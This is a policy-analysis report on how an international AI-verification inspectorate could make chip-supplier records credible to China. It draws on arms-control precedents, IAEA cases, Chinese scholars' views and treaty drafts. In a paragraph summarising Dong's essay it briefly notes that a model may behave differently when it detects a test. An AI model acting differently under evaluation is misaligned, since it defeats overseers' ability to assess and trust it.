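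*China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the treaty's shared monitoring network, consultations, inspections and confidence-building measures, but omits national technical means. Trust in national intelligence remains an issue. VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre, notes that the American official who presented evidence of a Chinese nuclear test in February 2026 acknowledged that some countries may not fully trust US assessments.

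A Dutch export record would pass some of Sha's tests. The Dutch government collects it in the Netherlands, from a Dutch company, under Dutch law, so it is hard to call espionage or an intrusion on Chinese sovereignty. ASML's service logs are more open to those charges, because engineers gather the information inside Chinese plants, where the owners let them in to repair machines, not to report on them. Sha's complaint about selectivity applies to both, since the Dutch government would choose which files to send.

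### Third-party information at the IAEA

The IAEA regularly receives third-party information, which is information that one state provides about another. China does not appear to have published a general rule on when the agency should use such information, so China's votes on the agency's board are the best available guide to its position.

In February 1993 American officials showed the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The board then called for a special inspection without a vote, and China did not block the request. Five weeks later, China voted against reporting North Korea to the UN Security Council.

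China made a similar distinction in 2011. In June it voted against reporting Syria to the Security Council over a suspected reactor that Israel had bombed. The United States had supplied intelligence in that case. That November the IAEA published evidence of possible nuclear weapons work in Iran, drawing partly on information from more than ten member states. The Chinese foreign ministry urged the agency to be fair and objective. China then voted for a resolution that expressed concern and asked Iran to cooperate, but did not send the matter to the Security Council.

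China therefore seems fairly tolerant of the IAEA examining other states' intelligence, and more worried about what happens afterwards. It has not been wholly consistent, voting in February 2006 to report Iran to the Security Council but in June 2025 against a resolution that found Iran in breach of its obligations. In all these votes, China was judging a third country with which it had friendly relations. The IAEA has never made a comparable finding about China, a recognised nuclear-weapon state that opens only selected civilian sites to inspection.

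In a 2016 interview with Heilmann, published as *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang*, Sha recalled that China was at first suspicious of any institution developed countries had set up, and saw the IAEA as a "watchdog" for their interests. China then joined, and the agency helped it bring its nuclear industry up to technical standards. By 1995, he said, Chinese officials were quite favourable towards the agency, and the test-ban negotiators used its list of 44 countries with nuclear capabilities to decide whose ratification the treaty would need.

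Sha was a retired diplomat giving a flattering account of his own time in office, but his explanation is plausible. It suggests that an inspectorate would gain Chinese support faster if it did something useful for China besides investigating it.

### The 2025 white paper

The Chinese government's latest general statement on arms control is the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (November 2025). It sets out no rule on intelligence or third-party information. It does present as an achievement the 701 inspections China had received under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. Chinese authorities are evidently used to foreign inspectors in commercial plants. However, those inspections mostly check what China has declared, which is very different from searching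 for undeclared plants.

The Chinese government supports "comprehensive, objective and impartial investigation" of suspected chemical attacks under the Chemical Weapons Convention and opposes bypassing the convention's procedure. It also wants a binding verification system for biological weapons. It is much more guarded about nuclear weapons, and says each country should decide for itself how transparent to be. An AI agreement might meet both attitudes, because the same chips can serve a shopping website or a military laboratory.

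Japan abandoned large numbers of chemical weapons in China at the end of the Second World War. In the white paper, the Chinese government also accuses Japan, a US ally, of still not providing "comprehensive, detailed and accurate information" about where they are. It asks Japan to collect this information, share it promptly and work with China to confirm leads. Beijing thus values Japanese records when they help China, but worries about what Japan has left out.

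Earlier in 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs told the United Nations in *Positions and views of the Government of China* (2025) that verification of nuclear disarmament must belong to a specific treaty, and that experts should not design a universal template in advance. The same reasoning would count against setting up an AI inspectorate before deciding what it should enforce. China also asked for consensus and non-discrimination, which would let it block a procedure that gave suppliers' home governments a special role.

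### Chinese specialists on verifying AI

Chinese officials have said little about verification in their statements on AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a useful check because its publisher, MIRI, an American research institute that warns of AI catastrophe, was looking for encouraging quotations. It found official support for discussing an international AI institution under the United Nations, and calls from Xi Jinping for monitoring and early warning, but none of the official statements it quotes offers to accept foreign inspectors or foreign records. Scholars have been more specific, though they do not speak for the government.

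*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) makes the most direct Chinese case for verification. Dong Ting is an associate professor at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing. Dong thinks governments should cooperate first and rebuild trust afterwards, the reverse of what they often say. Cold War arms control used seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections so that neither side had to rely on the other's good intentions.

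Dong wants developers to test models for dangerous abilities before release, using tests that third parties can repeat. After release, systems could keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Cryptography could prove some of these facts to an outsider without revealing the model. Dong concludes that verification must be "continuous, independent and jointly designed", because developers update models quickly and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

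The essay is about AI models, but its objections also apply to chip data. Dong argues that Beijing cannot separate an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models from those companies' interests. A Chinese official could say the same of a chip count from TSMC, whose largest customers are American. Supplier records also fail the test of joint design, because ASML keeps its files to run a business and the Dutch government keeps licence records to enforce controls that China condemns. Dong also complains that the vocabulary of AI safety gives export controls "a respectable name".

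However, Dong accepts that verification should be adversarial, since arms-control regimes have always assumed that states might cheat. Although Dong does not discuss this, records that were never meant for inspectors, such as old invoices, could help detect cheating, because a state that prepared for the official tests might have overlooked them.

Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of the same centre, asks for less in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. She proposes emergency contacts between government agencies and a joint technical working group that would meet regularly to compare ways of testing models and reporting incidents. She also wants meetings in third countries where scientists can disagree openly without worrying about later trouble with travel or their employers.

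Dong hopes that better tools will reduce the need for trust, but Xiao, Dong's colleague, thinks the main obstacles are political and that official talks will probably need "a minimum level of mutual confidence". She suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. In November, Washington tightened chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit. If Xiao is right, even a good method of checking Dutch files might fail when the files arrive soon after such a move.

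Sun (2026) is more doubtful about verification. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, he writes that nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities are so sensitive that mutual transparency will be difficult in the near term. He lists verification problems and a lack of strategic trust among the obstacles, and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects. If Beijing regards its most advanced chip plants as a strategic capability, his argument would rule out inspecting them for now.

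The May 2026 newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* translates comments by Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai. She supports exchanging incident reports and methods of testing models, but says China would not accept a passive place in "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US". She also warns against using AI security as a reason to treat civilian AI and cloud services as security threats. An inspectorate that asked who was renting processors in a Gulf data centre would have to address that concern.

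Neither Sun nor Cai rejects all outside verification. Sun's objection is about timing and subject, and Cai's is about reciprocity. None of the four Chinese specialists discusses whether China should believe records from ASML, TSMC or Japanese suppliers, and no others seem to have addressed it publicly.

These views are also less varied than the number of names suggests. Dong, Xiao and Sun all work at the same centre, which takes part in unofficial talks with Americans and has a professional interest in dialogue. Officials who think foreign verification is a trap have less reason to publish essays about it in English.

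### Nvidia and the H20 chip

A Chinese regulator's dispute with Nvidia in 2025 gives a better idea of how security officials see data from foreign hardware. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company over suspected security risks in its H20, an AI chip designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and said that, according to American experts, Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents.

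Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, meaning hidden ways for an outsider to get in. The regulator does not seem to have published any technical evidence that the H20 had one, but its suspicion was not absurd. Two weeks later, Reuters reported that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips to catch smugglers sending them to China. The devices were not a feature of the H20, but the report would still have alarmed a Chinese official.

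The regulator may also have had an industrial motive. Washington had allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales only a few weeks earlier, and Beijing wanted Chinese companies to buy more domestic chips. A security scare would have helped with that whether or not officials believed it. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

The summons is weak evidence of how China would view sales records, which show where a chip went without the chip transmitting anything. It is stronger evidence that China would object to any scheme in which American-designed hardware inside the country sends its location abroad. China could be similarly suspicious of a Dutch lithography machine that sent signals from a Chinese plant to its maker, particularly if Washington could demand the data.

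It also exposes a difficulty in Dong's proposal. Tamper-evident records of what an AI system does have to come from hardware or software that someone makes. Beijing would suspect a back door if Nvidia made it, as Washington would if Huawei did. Software has already caused a similar dispute. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database described a flaw in Anthropic's Claude as a back door, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude. Joint design would have to extend to the recording equipment, which is much harder than agreeing on a form for reporting chip deliveries.

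### Public opinion

No published survey appears to have asked people in China whether they would believe Dutch export records, Japanese delivery notes or a UN inspectorate's findings about AI. The nearest surveys measure general feelings about countries. In autumn 2024 the Japanese think tank Genron NPO and a Chinese partner surveyed 1,500 adults in ten Chinese cities, and 87.7 percent had an unfavourable impression of Japan, up from 62.9 percent a year earlier.

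A Chinese leader might learn from that result how unpopular it would be to accept a Japanese accusation. The result doesn't show whether the accusation would be believable, since Japanese companies' records are very unlikely to have become much less accurate in a year. The respondents were also all city residents, and they were asked about a whole country. Officials in ministries and security agencies would assess a supplier's file, and they could compare it with Chinese companies' own purchase records.

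## Passing the data through an inspectorate: joint analysis and rebuttal

Chinese officials could check a Dutch file against Chinese companies' purchase records in private, but other governments would not see the result. If an inspectorate did the checking and Chinese experts took part, Beijing would find it harder to dismiss a file that passed, and the Dutch would face consequences for one that failed. Researchers have already drafted several versions of such a body for AI, relying heavily on data from chip suppliers but giving little attention to whether China would believe the suppliers.

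### What the AI treaty proposals provide

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the most detailed draft and sets out a treaty article by article. The treaty would ban the largest AI training runs and move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored sites. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would coordinate the tracking of new AI chips from the factory to the data centre.

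Neither the United States nor China would have to trust the technical body, because each would run its own verification effort with its intelligence agencies, and the body would have to give both of them everything it received, unfiltered. If ASML sent its service records to the body, Beijing would get the same copy as Washington. But Washington could later base an accusation on those records. ASML and TSMC would also be handing customer data to two rival intelligence services, whereas Carnegie and Carson had in mind a body that would keep such data confidential.

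Any member could ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, but the council would have to approve it by consensus. America's allies could therefore never outvote China. But China and the United States could each block inspections of themselves, so a dispute over a Dutch file might go unresolved. The draft also lets states take "protective actions" as a last resort, up to military strikes, if they have credible evidence of a serious violation. The council would review each action but would not have to approve it beforehand. Because such evidence could be used to justify a military strike, it matters a great deal who decides whether it is credible.

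Scher and colleagues also consider supply-chain tracking very useful for foreign governments trying to find hidden clusters of any size from 100,000 H100s down to 16, whereas satellites become unreliable at about 1,000. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favour tracking chips because developers may learn to spread one training run over many small data centres, which are hard to find, while the chips all come through a narrow supply chain. They add that export controls could make monitoring easier by concentrating chips in fewer countries. That may be true, but a Chinese official would notice that the inspectors were benefiting from a policy designed to hold back China's industry.

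The MIRI draft would also change ASML's position by requiring the council's consent for every sale of equipment for making AI chips, even a sale between two members. Beijing and Washington would both know about a new machine before it left the Netherlands, so nobody would have to wonder later why the Dutch had produced the sales file. The rule would not help with machines ASML had already delivered.

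*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre in a country not strongly aligned with either side. Both sides would inspect the building and the software, and the software would examine secret data and release only the verdict. The report takes no position on whether an international institution is desirable.

They also distinguish between authentic information, which is true as far as the sender knows, and complete information, which leaves out nothing relevant, a distinction that fits supplier records well. A receiver can often test authenticity, but they warn that proving completeness "may even be impossible" in some fields, because the receiver would need evidence that no other records exist. As partial remedies, they suggest that the sender could show that every possible source feeds into the reporting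 channel, or supply several kinds of evidence that would be hard to doctor consistently.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. An institution supplies the inspectors 47 percent of the time in multilateral treaties and 5 percent of the time in bilateral ones, where the parties nearly always inspect each other. The researchers conclude that a multilateral AI treaty needs a purpose-built inspectorate, and they list semiconductor export data, power-grid data and patterns of cloud use among the things it should monitor continuously.

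They argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. This is plausible, but their figures don't test it, because they show only who does the inspecting and not whether accused governments believed the results. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms also operated without institutional inspectors.

Their proposal for automatic triggers is more useful here. An anomaly in the data would start an inquiry without any state having to make an accusation, which states have been unwilling to do when the violator has a powerful patron. A Dutch minister would also be reluctant to accuse Beijing after the Nexperia export stop.

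None of these proposals seems to directly address the bias of supplier states. Scher and colleagues plan carefully for distrust between the US and China, but treat the narrow supply chain as a technical advantage. Andersson Sundén and colleagues deliberately set US-China politics aside. Harack and colleagues consider the neutrality of the country that hosts a data centre, but say much less about the country that supplies the data.

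*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classifies the analysis of customs data as a national technical means, because a government can do it without the suspect's permission. China spent two years in the 1990s trying to keep evidence from national technical means out of the test-ban treaty. The paper also notes that a state can evade customs checks by making its own chips or using older ones.

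### What existing treaties give an accused state

The monitoring stations for the test-ban treaty belong to the states that host them, so the treaty already has to make national data acceptable to everyone. It does this mainly through openness. The treaty text (CTBTO 2023) requires the secretariat to give all members all the data, raw and processed, and to explain its methods of analysis to any member that asks. Chinese seismologists can therefore repeat the calculations themselves.

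A state can also offer data from a station outside the official network. The state pays the secretariat to certify the equipment and arrange a way to authenticate the data, and the Executive Council has to agree. Any member with a concern can then have the secretariat request data from that station. This would be a good model for ASML's service database, because China could ask for records that the Dutch had not chosen to send.

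The timetable is tight. A state asked for clarification through the council has 48 hours to reply. If another state requests an on-site inspection, the accused state has 72 hours to explain itself, and the council must vote within 96 hours of the request. The accused state can join the discussion but cannot vote, because it is a party to the dispute. Since the treaty has never taken effect, nobody knows whether governments could meet these deadlines.

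The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out detailed inspection rules that are already in force. A state can reject proposed inspectors in advance, but it can't remove one from a team after learning that the team is coming. Its representatives may watch everything the inspectors do. The state can also have copies of the data gathered at its facilities and keep part of every sample. If samples go abroad for analysis, at least two laboratories certified by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons must test them.

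Within a day of finishing, the inspectors give the state their preliminary findings in writing. Its representative signs to acknowledge seeing them, which does not imply agreement. The final report follows within ten days of the inspection. Inspectors who disagree with each other can attach their own observations, and the state can attach written comments. The organisation's director-general receives the report and its attachments within 30 days of the inspection.

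These rights are generous, but they cover only what inspectors collect at the site. China could receive every photograph and half of every sample and still never see the American intelligence that started the inquiry.

Copying the wording into a new treaty would not be enough either. Milbrath said in a conference presentation that the test-ban treaty's rule on sharing samples appears to come from the chemical weapons rule, written a few years earlier. Delegates working on the test-ban inspection manual have struggled to agree on what the rule means, including whether the inspected state gets its share before, during or after the analysis. At Fukushima, the organisers settled such details in advance, down to which valve filled which bottle. For AI, two laboratories could take apart processors from the same rack, but they would first have to agree on who chose the processors.

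Iran's dispute with the IAEA is a warning about evidence that the accused cannot see. In 2005 American officials showed the agency material that US intelligence had obtained the year before, reportedly from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. The material described work on explosives, uranium and the redesign of a missile warhead. In a 2007 work plan, the agency promised Iran access to the documents in its possession, and Iran promised to give its assessment of them.

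The agency could only partly keep its promise, because the states that had supplied the documents controlled who could have copies. In May 2008 it reported that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and had no permission to give copies to Iran. Iran answered in 117 pages that the documents were forgeries. It later complained that they lacked the secrecy markings of real documents, and that it could not fairly be asked to refute papers it had not received. But it acknowledged that some details were correct, saying the work was for civilian purposes or conventional weapons. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, publicly urged the supplying states to let him share more.

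Iran had a fair complaint, but it was also hiding something. In December 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated programme of work relevant to a nuclear bomb before the end of 2003. Iran might have refused to cooperate even if it had been given copies of every page. But the lack of copies gave it a respectable excuse for years and friendly governments a reason to take its side.

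The agency was following a common rule among intelligence services that anyone who receives secret information needs the originator's permission to pass it on. Scher and colleagues suggest that their technical body might borrow such practices to protect secrets, but they don't explain how this would fit with the body's duty to pass everything to both Washington and Beijing. If the body had to share everything regardless, American agencies would probably send it very little.

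### One service record, step by step

Suppose one of the four lithography machines in the made-up case broke down last spring. An ASML engineer went to repair it and wrote a service log with the serial number, the date, the street address and the reading on the machine's exposure counter. The address is in China and matches no declared plant. The counter had risen by 700,000 in the six months since the last visit. At 30 exposures per wafer, the machine was processing about 3,900 wafers a month, and the plant was processing about 15,600 if the other three machines were equally busy.

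ASML should have a standing duty to send this log to the inspectorate, whether or not anyone suspects a violation. It would report every service visit, for every customer in every country, within perhaps two weeks, and a computer would compare the addresses with the list of declared plants. This would make it much harder to withhold evidence selectively, and an American tip could not have prompted a report that was due anyway. The supplier states' interests could still affect what the treaty made reportable. For example, a duty that covered lithography machines but not rented processors would expose Chinese factories more than American cloud companies.

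ASML might also leave some visits out. To test for this, the inspectorate could choose 50 machines at random from chipmakers' own inventories and look for their logs. If ASML was omitting 5 percent of its machines, the check would have a 92 percent chance of catching at least one. If it was omitting 2 percent, the chance would fall to 64 percent. The test would miss machines in undeclared plants, so the inspectorate would also need ASML's production and delivery records.

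To authenticate the log, ASML's system could send the inspectorate a digital fingerprint on the day of the visit. This is a short code calculated from the log's contents, so it would no longer match if anyone later changed the address. Harack and colleagues want data centres to record their computations with similar fingerprints. ASML could not rewrite a fingerprinted log unnoticed, even under pressure from Washington, and the inspectorate would know that the log existed even if ASML failed to send it. However, the fingerprint would not reveal a lie that the engineer had written in the original log. Logs from before the agreement would have no fingerprint, so the analysts would have to compare them with the customer's copies.

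The inspectorate also needs a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held the log. It should show, for example, whether ASML had to give American officials the details first, as the MATCH Act's licence rule might require. The analysts could then allow for ASML's dependence on American officials, though the record would not remove it. The record also would not show a telephone call, or an American agency reading ASML's email.

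The analysts then compare the log with other evidence. A false delivery address is less of a worry here than in the sales file, because the engineer had to go to the building where the machine was. Japanese photoresist deliveries could confirm that the plant was busy, and so could the Chinese owner's electricity bills, which don't come from an American ally. The analysts should look at American satellite photographs last, after writing down what they think the other evidence shows. Comparing sources helps to expose a log slanted for political reasons, but it helps much less if all the evidence ultimately comes from governments with the same interests.

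A team of Chinese and American experts, and others from countries such as Brazil, should analyze the data. Each expert would reach a conclusion before hearing the others, and ASML's engineers would explain the log but have no say in the result. This reduces the risk that an ally suspicious of China will treat an ambiguous log as a violation. The Chinese expert may be under instructions from Beijing, even if the treaty forbids it, as the test-ban treaty does for its staff. Other governments would then learn much more from his agreement than from his objection.

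China should receive the log, the custody record and the analysts' working papers. To avoid repeating the Iran dispute, the treaty could let inspectors use evidence the accused has not seen to decide where to look, but not to support a finding. Secret American intelligence could then lead the analysts to the log, but the log would have to support the finding without it. The intelligence would still influence which logs the analysts examined, so disclosure would not fully solve the selection problem.

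China would then have perhaps ten days to reply. It might say that the address belonged to a training centre, or that the company had declared the plant under another name. It should also be able to demand further records, such as ASML's logs for the other three machines or for similar address errors elsewhere. This right matters more than the right to reply, because it gives China access to evidence that its accusers did not select. China would still have to trust that ASML had handed over all the records requested. The inspectorate would attach China's reply to its report and answer each point in writing.

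The finding should separate what the log proves from what it suggests. The log is strong evidence that a particular machine was at a particular address on a particular day. Together with the declared list, it shows that China failed to declare a plant. It provides almost no evidence of whether the plant makes AI processors or phone chips, which only a visit would settle. If governments vote on whether to order a visit, their interests and pressure from Washington would again influence the result, so the threshold should be too high for America's allies to reach alone. The treaty should also specify in advance what happens after each kind of finding, which the Fukushima arrangement apparently did not.

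### Objections to disclosure and rebuttal

Sharing evidence with the accused can expose secret sources and commercial information. Intelligence agencies have good reason to worry about this, but a service log doesn't come from an informant, and the Chinese plant's owner already knows what the engineer did. The main risk is that the American and Brazilian analysts, rather than the Chinese one, could learn the owner's business secrets.

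The difficulty is greater when the log comes from an American plant, because a Chinese analyst would learn how hard the plant was running its machines. The neutral data centre could help by comparing all the logs with the declared list and releasing only the mismatches. But Harack and colleagues concede that some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. For a few hundred logs, a guarded reading room with no internet connection might be enough.

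A right of reply also gives the accused state time to hide things. This matters less for a lithography machine, which is very hard to move in ten days, than for a rack of AI processors, which a van can carry away overnight. Existing procedures deal with delay by running several steps at once. Under the test-ban treaty, the secretariat starts preparing an inspection while the accused state is still writing its answer, and the team must arrive within six days of the request. In the MIRI draft, the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. If the council orders an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours, and officials may meanwhile check people and vehicles leaving. An inspectorate could combine these rules by giving China ten days to dispute the log but only one day to object to guards checking what leaves the site.

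One objection is that Chinese analysts may learn how to avoid detection next time. They already know that ASML keeps service logs, so they would learn little from seeing one. They would learn more from seeing how the inspectorate decides which mismatches to pursue. The inspectorate could guard against this by adding some random checks and by keeping the details of pending cases from all national officials, including Americans. If a plant stopped calling ASML to avoid leaving records, its machines would perform worse, at least until Chinese engineers could maintain them. Over several years, though, the objection is strong, because China would have more reason to replace the foreign suppliers whose records the system relied on if the system worked well.

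Selective reporting is harder to answer, because joint analysis can only examine what somebody has sent. If Washington gave the inspectorate ten leads a year, all about China, mixed teams might confirm every one and the inspectorate would still present a very one-sided picture. The standing duty solves this for service logs but not for intelligence. The inspectorate could at least publish how many leads each government had supplied and which countries they concerned, and reserve a fixed share of its inspections for randomly chosen sites.

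Taiwan cannot easily be a party to these arrangements, yet TSMC's records are the best evidence of how many AI processors exist. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the IAEA under which the agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants. This may be the most practical precedent, but it would make the United States a party to the inspection of TSMC, and Beijing could hardly regard the results as independent of Washington. A contract directly between the inspectorate and TSMC would avoid this problem, provided it did not address Taiwan's status. Taipei would still have to allow it, and would probably ask Washington first.

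Even then, Taiwan would be giving up a lot. If Chinese inspectors could enter TSMC's plants, Beijing would not need to trust Taiwanese paperwork, but Taipei would see the inspectors as spies. Taiwan would more easily accept inspectors from other countries, with cameras whose pictures China could check, but Beijing would find this somewhat less convincing.

### Reporting in both directions

The simplest way to make supplier data more credible to China would be to collect the same data about the United States. ASML would report its service visits to American plants on the same form and by the same deadline. TSMC would report how many processors it had made for Nvidia and where it had sent them, and Nvidia and the server makers would have to account for them after that. The MIRI draft would already provide much of this data, because its tracking rules apply to every member and the technical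 body could not withhold the results from China.

Reciprocal reporting would make an ally's silence more informative. In the earlier example, silence from an ally that suppressed half of its adverse reports lowered Beijing's estimate of the chance of an American violation only from 10 percent to 6.9 percent. If the standing duty and random audits cut suppression to one adverse report in ten, silence would lower the estimate to 3.7 percent, compared with 2.7 percent if the ally suppressed none.

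American companies would object that China could learn from the reports how fast they were expanding. The inspectorate could release totals after a few months and keep the individual addresses in the reading room. Washington might still refuse, and Chinese officials would then have good reason to treat the scheme as surveillance of China.

Records from China's own suppliers could be useful. The Chinese company Innolight has been a leading maker of optical transceivers, the small devices that send data along glass fibres between AI processors, and American companies have been among its main customers. If a type of data centre needs two or three transceivers per processor, a delivery of 250,000 would suggest that the customer was installing about 83,000 to 125,000 processors. The estimate is rough because designs vary and customers keep spares, but Beijing would get it from a company that the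 US government does not control. A large gap between this estimate and TSMC's figures would be worth investigating.

Chinese toolmakers and chipmakers should report too, because only they can count the machines and processors that China builds for itself. American officials would distrust those counts at least as much as Chinese officials distrust ASML's, and for similar reasons. Both governments would then need the inspectorate to test the other side's records fairly, and each would know that if it used an excuse to reject a Dutch or Chinese log, the other could use the same excuse in the next case.
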